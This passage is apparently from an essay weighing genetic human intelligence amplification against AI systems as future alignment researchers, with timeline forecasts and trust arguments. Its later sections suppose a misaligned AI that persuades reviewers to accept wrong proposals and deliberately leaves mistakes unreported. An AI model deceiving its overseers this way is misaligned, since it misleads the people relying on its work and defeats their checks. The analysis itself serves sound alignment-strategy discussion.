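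The question would be simpler if only alignment researchers became more intelligent. Muehlhauser thought it would be very hard to reserve intelligence amplification for them by keeping it secret, and Benson-Tilsen considers restricting access both impractical and ethically troubling. But a government or a donor could get part of the same effect by moving able people from capabilities research to alignment research. That would slow capabilities research and speed up alignment research, whereas raising everyone's ability would speed up both.

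### Whether amplified people could arrive in time

Benson-Tilsen prefers genetic methods. In *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see*, he says that they are quite likely to work and could also reduce disease, but that they can help only future children and are harder to improve by trial and error. He has guessed that with roughly $200 million to $1 billion, scientists could plausibly develop a strong version in 5 to 10 years. A critic commenting on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* allowed another 20 to 25 years for the children to grow up. Benson-Tilsen replied that 15 to 20 might be enough, since the mathematician John von Neumann was making important contributions at about 20. His figures imply that the first amplified researchers would start work between about 2046 and 2056. Another commenter guessed that amplification would take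 roughly 50 years in total.

AI may match the best human researchers much sooner. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Roughly, this means a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's best human researchers and no AI. The forecasters belong to the AI Futures Project, and even the member who expected this soonest had previously given it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

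They changed their minds mainly because of an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. The estimate is rough, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by a total speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. The forecasters also published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. But even their slower simple methods gave a date of mid-2028, and if that were ten years too early, the first amplified children would still be unborn or in primary school.

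In response to the objection that AGI will come too soon, Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* argues that people shouldn't be so confident that it will arrive within a decade or two. It adds that visible progress on amplification might make AGI seem less necessary, and that the work would be valuable even if AGI probably does come soon. The last point can be true, but the expected benefit shrinks as the chance of having enough time falls. Suppose that there is a 10% chance of AGI taking more than 30 years, and that amplified researchers would raise the chance of success from 15% to 47% in that case but make no difference otherwise. Overall, they would add about 3 percentage points, which would still be worth a great deal if everyone's life were at stake.

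Yudkowsky and Soares agree that amplification can't win a race against AI development. They say that many amplified researchers might need years or decades to solve alignment, and that governments would first have to shut down frontier AI development. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that more intelligent people might also be better at designing treaties and institutions. But people of present ability would have to make the treaty that gives these more intelligent people time to grow up. Methods for adults, such as brain implants, would be faster but are more speculative.

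### When the abler researchers are AI systems

If the forecast is right, the first researchers to surpass today's best will be AI systems. Companies won't have to wait for them to grow up, and can run many copies. But people don't know whether they can trust these systems.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as the main difference between the two plans. They describe people as "pre-aligned", because even the most intelligent have the same kind of brain and the same basic social motives as everyone else. They admit that people with amplified intelligence might try to seize power, so they would start with visibly kind people, raise their intelligence slowly and design institutions to keep them honest. An AI might sound like a person without having any of people's basic social motives. They think an AI clever enough to solve alignment would also be clever enough to be dangerous, and that people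 couldn't check whether its solution was safe.

The earlier calculation about proposals shows how much depends on the AI's motives. Suppose an AI raises the share of proposals that are correct from 1% to 10%. If its mistakes are honest and people still accept 20% of the wrong proposals, an accepted proposal has a 33% chance of being correct, up from 4%. If the AI wants its wrong proposals to succeed and persuades people to accept 80% of them, the chance is only 11%. Even 11% may be too high, because an AI with bad motives might offer no correct proposals at all. Human reviewers would then have less reason to believe the arguments they see, even though those arguments would be more persuasive.

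This problem is smaller for work that people can check without trusting whoever did it. A proof checker rejects a bad proof regardless of its author's motives. An AI could search training records for mistakes like the ones that exposed models' reasoning to the scoring system, and engineers could confirm each one it reported, though it might leave some out on purpose. Nobody has a comparable way to check that a much more capable AI will behave well in situations that people can't test.

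Lifland and colleagues say that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would put people in an extremely bad position. They call for a pause or substantial slowdown, ideally across the industry and followed by an international agreement. That would give human researchers more time to work out which AI systems they can trust, and to use those systems for alignment research without also speeding up capabilities.

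Without a slowdown, AI systems that do research would probably speed up both alignment and capabilities work, as amplified people might. But companies have more control over what their AI systems work on than anyone would have over amplified people. A company could assign most of these systems to alignment as soon as they became useful. It would then fall behind any competitor that assigned its systems to capabilities, so it has the same reason to put speed first as a software company that uses its programmers' extra ability to add features.
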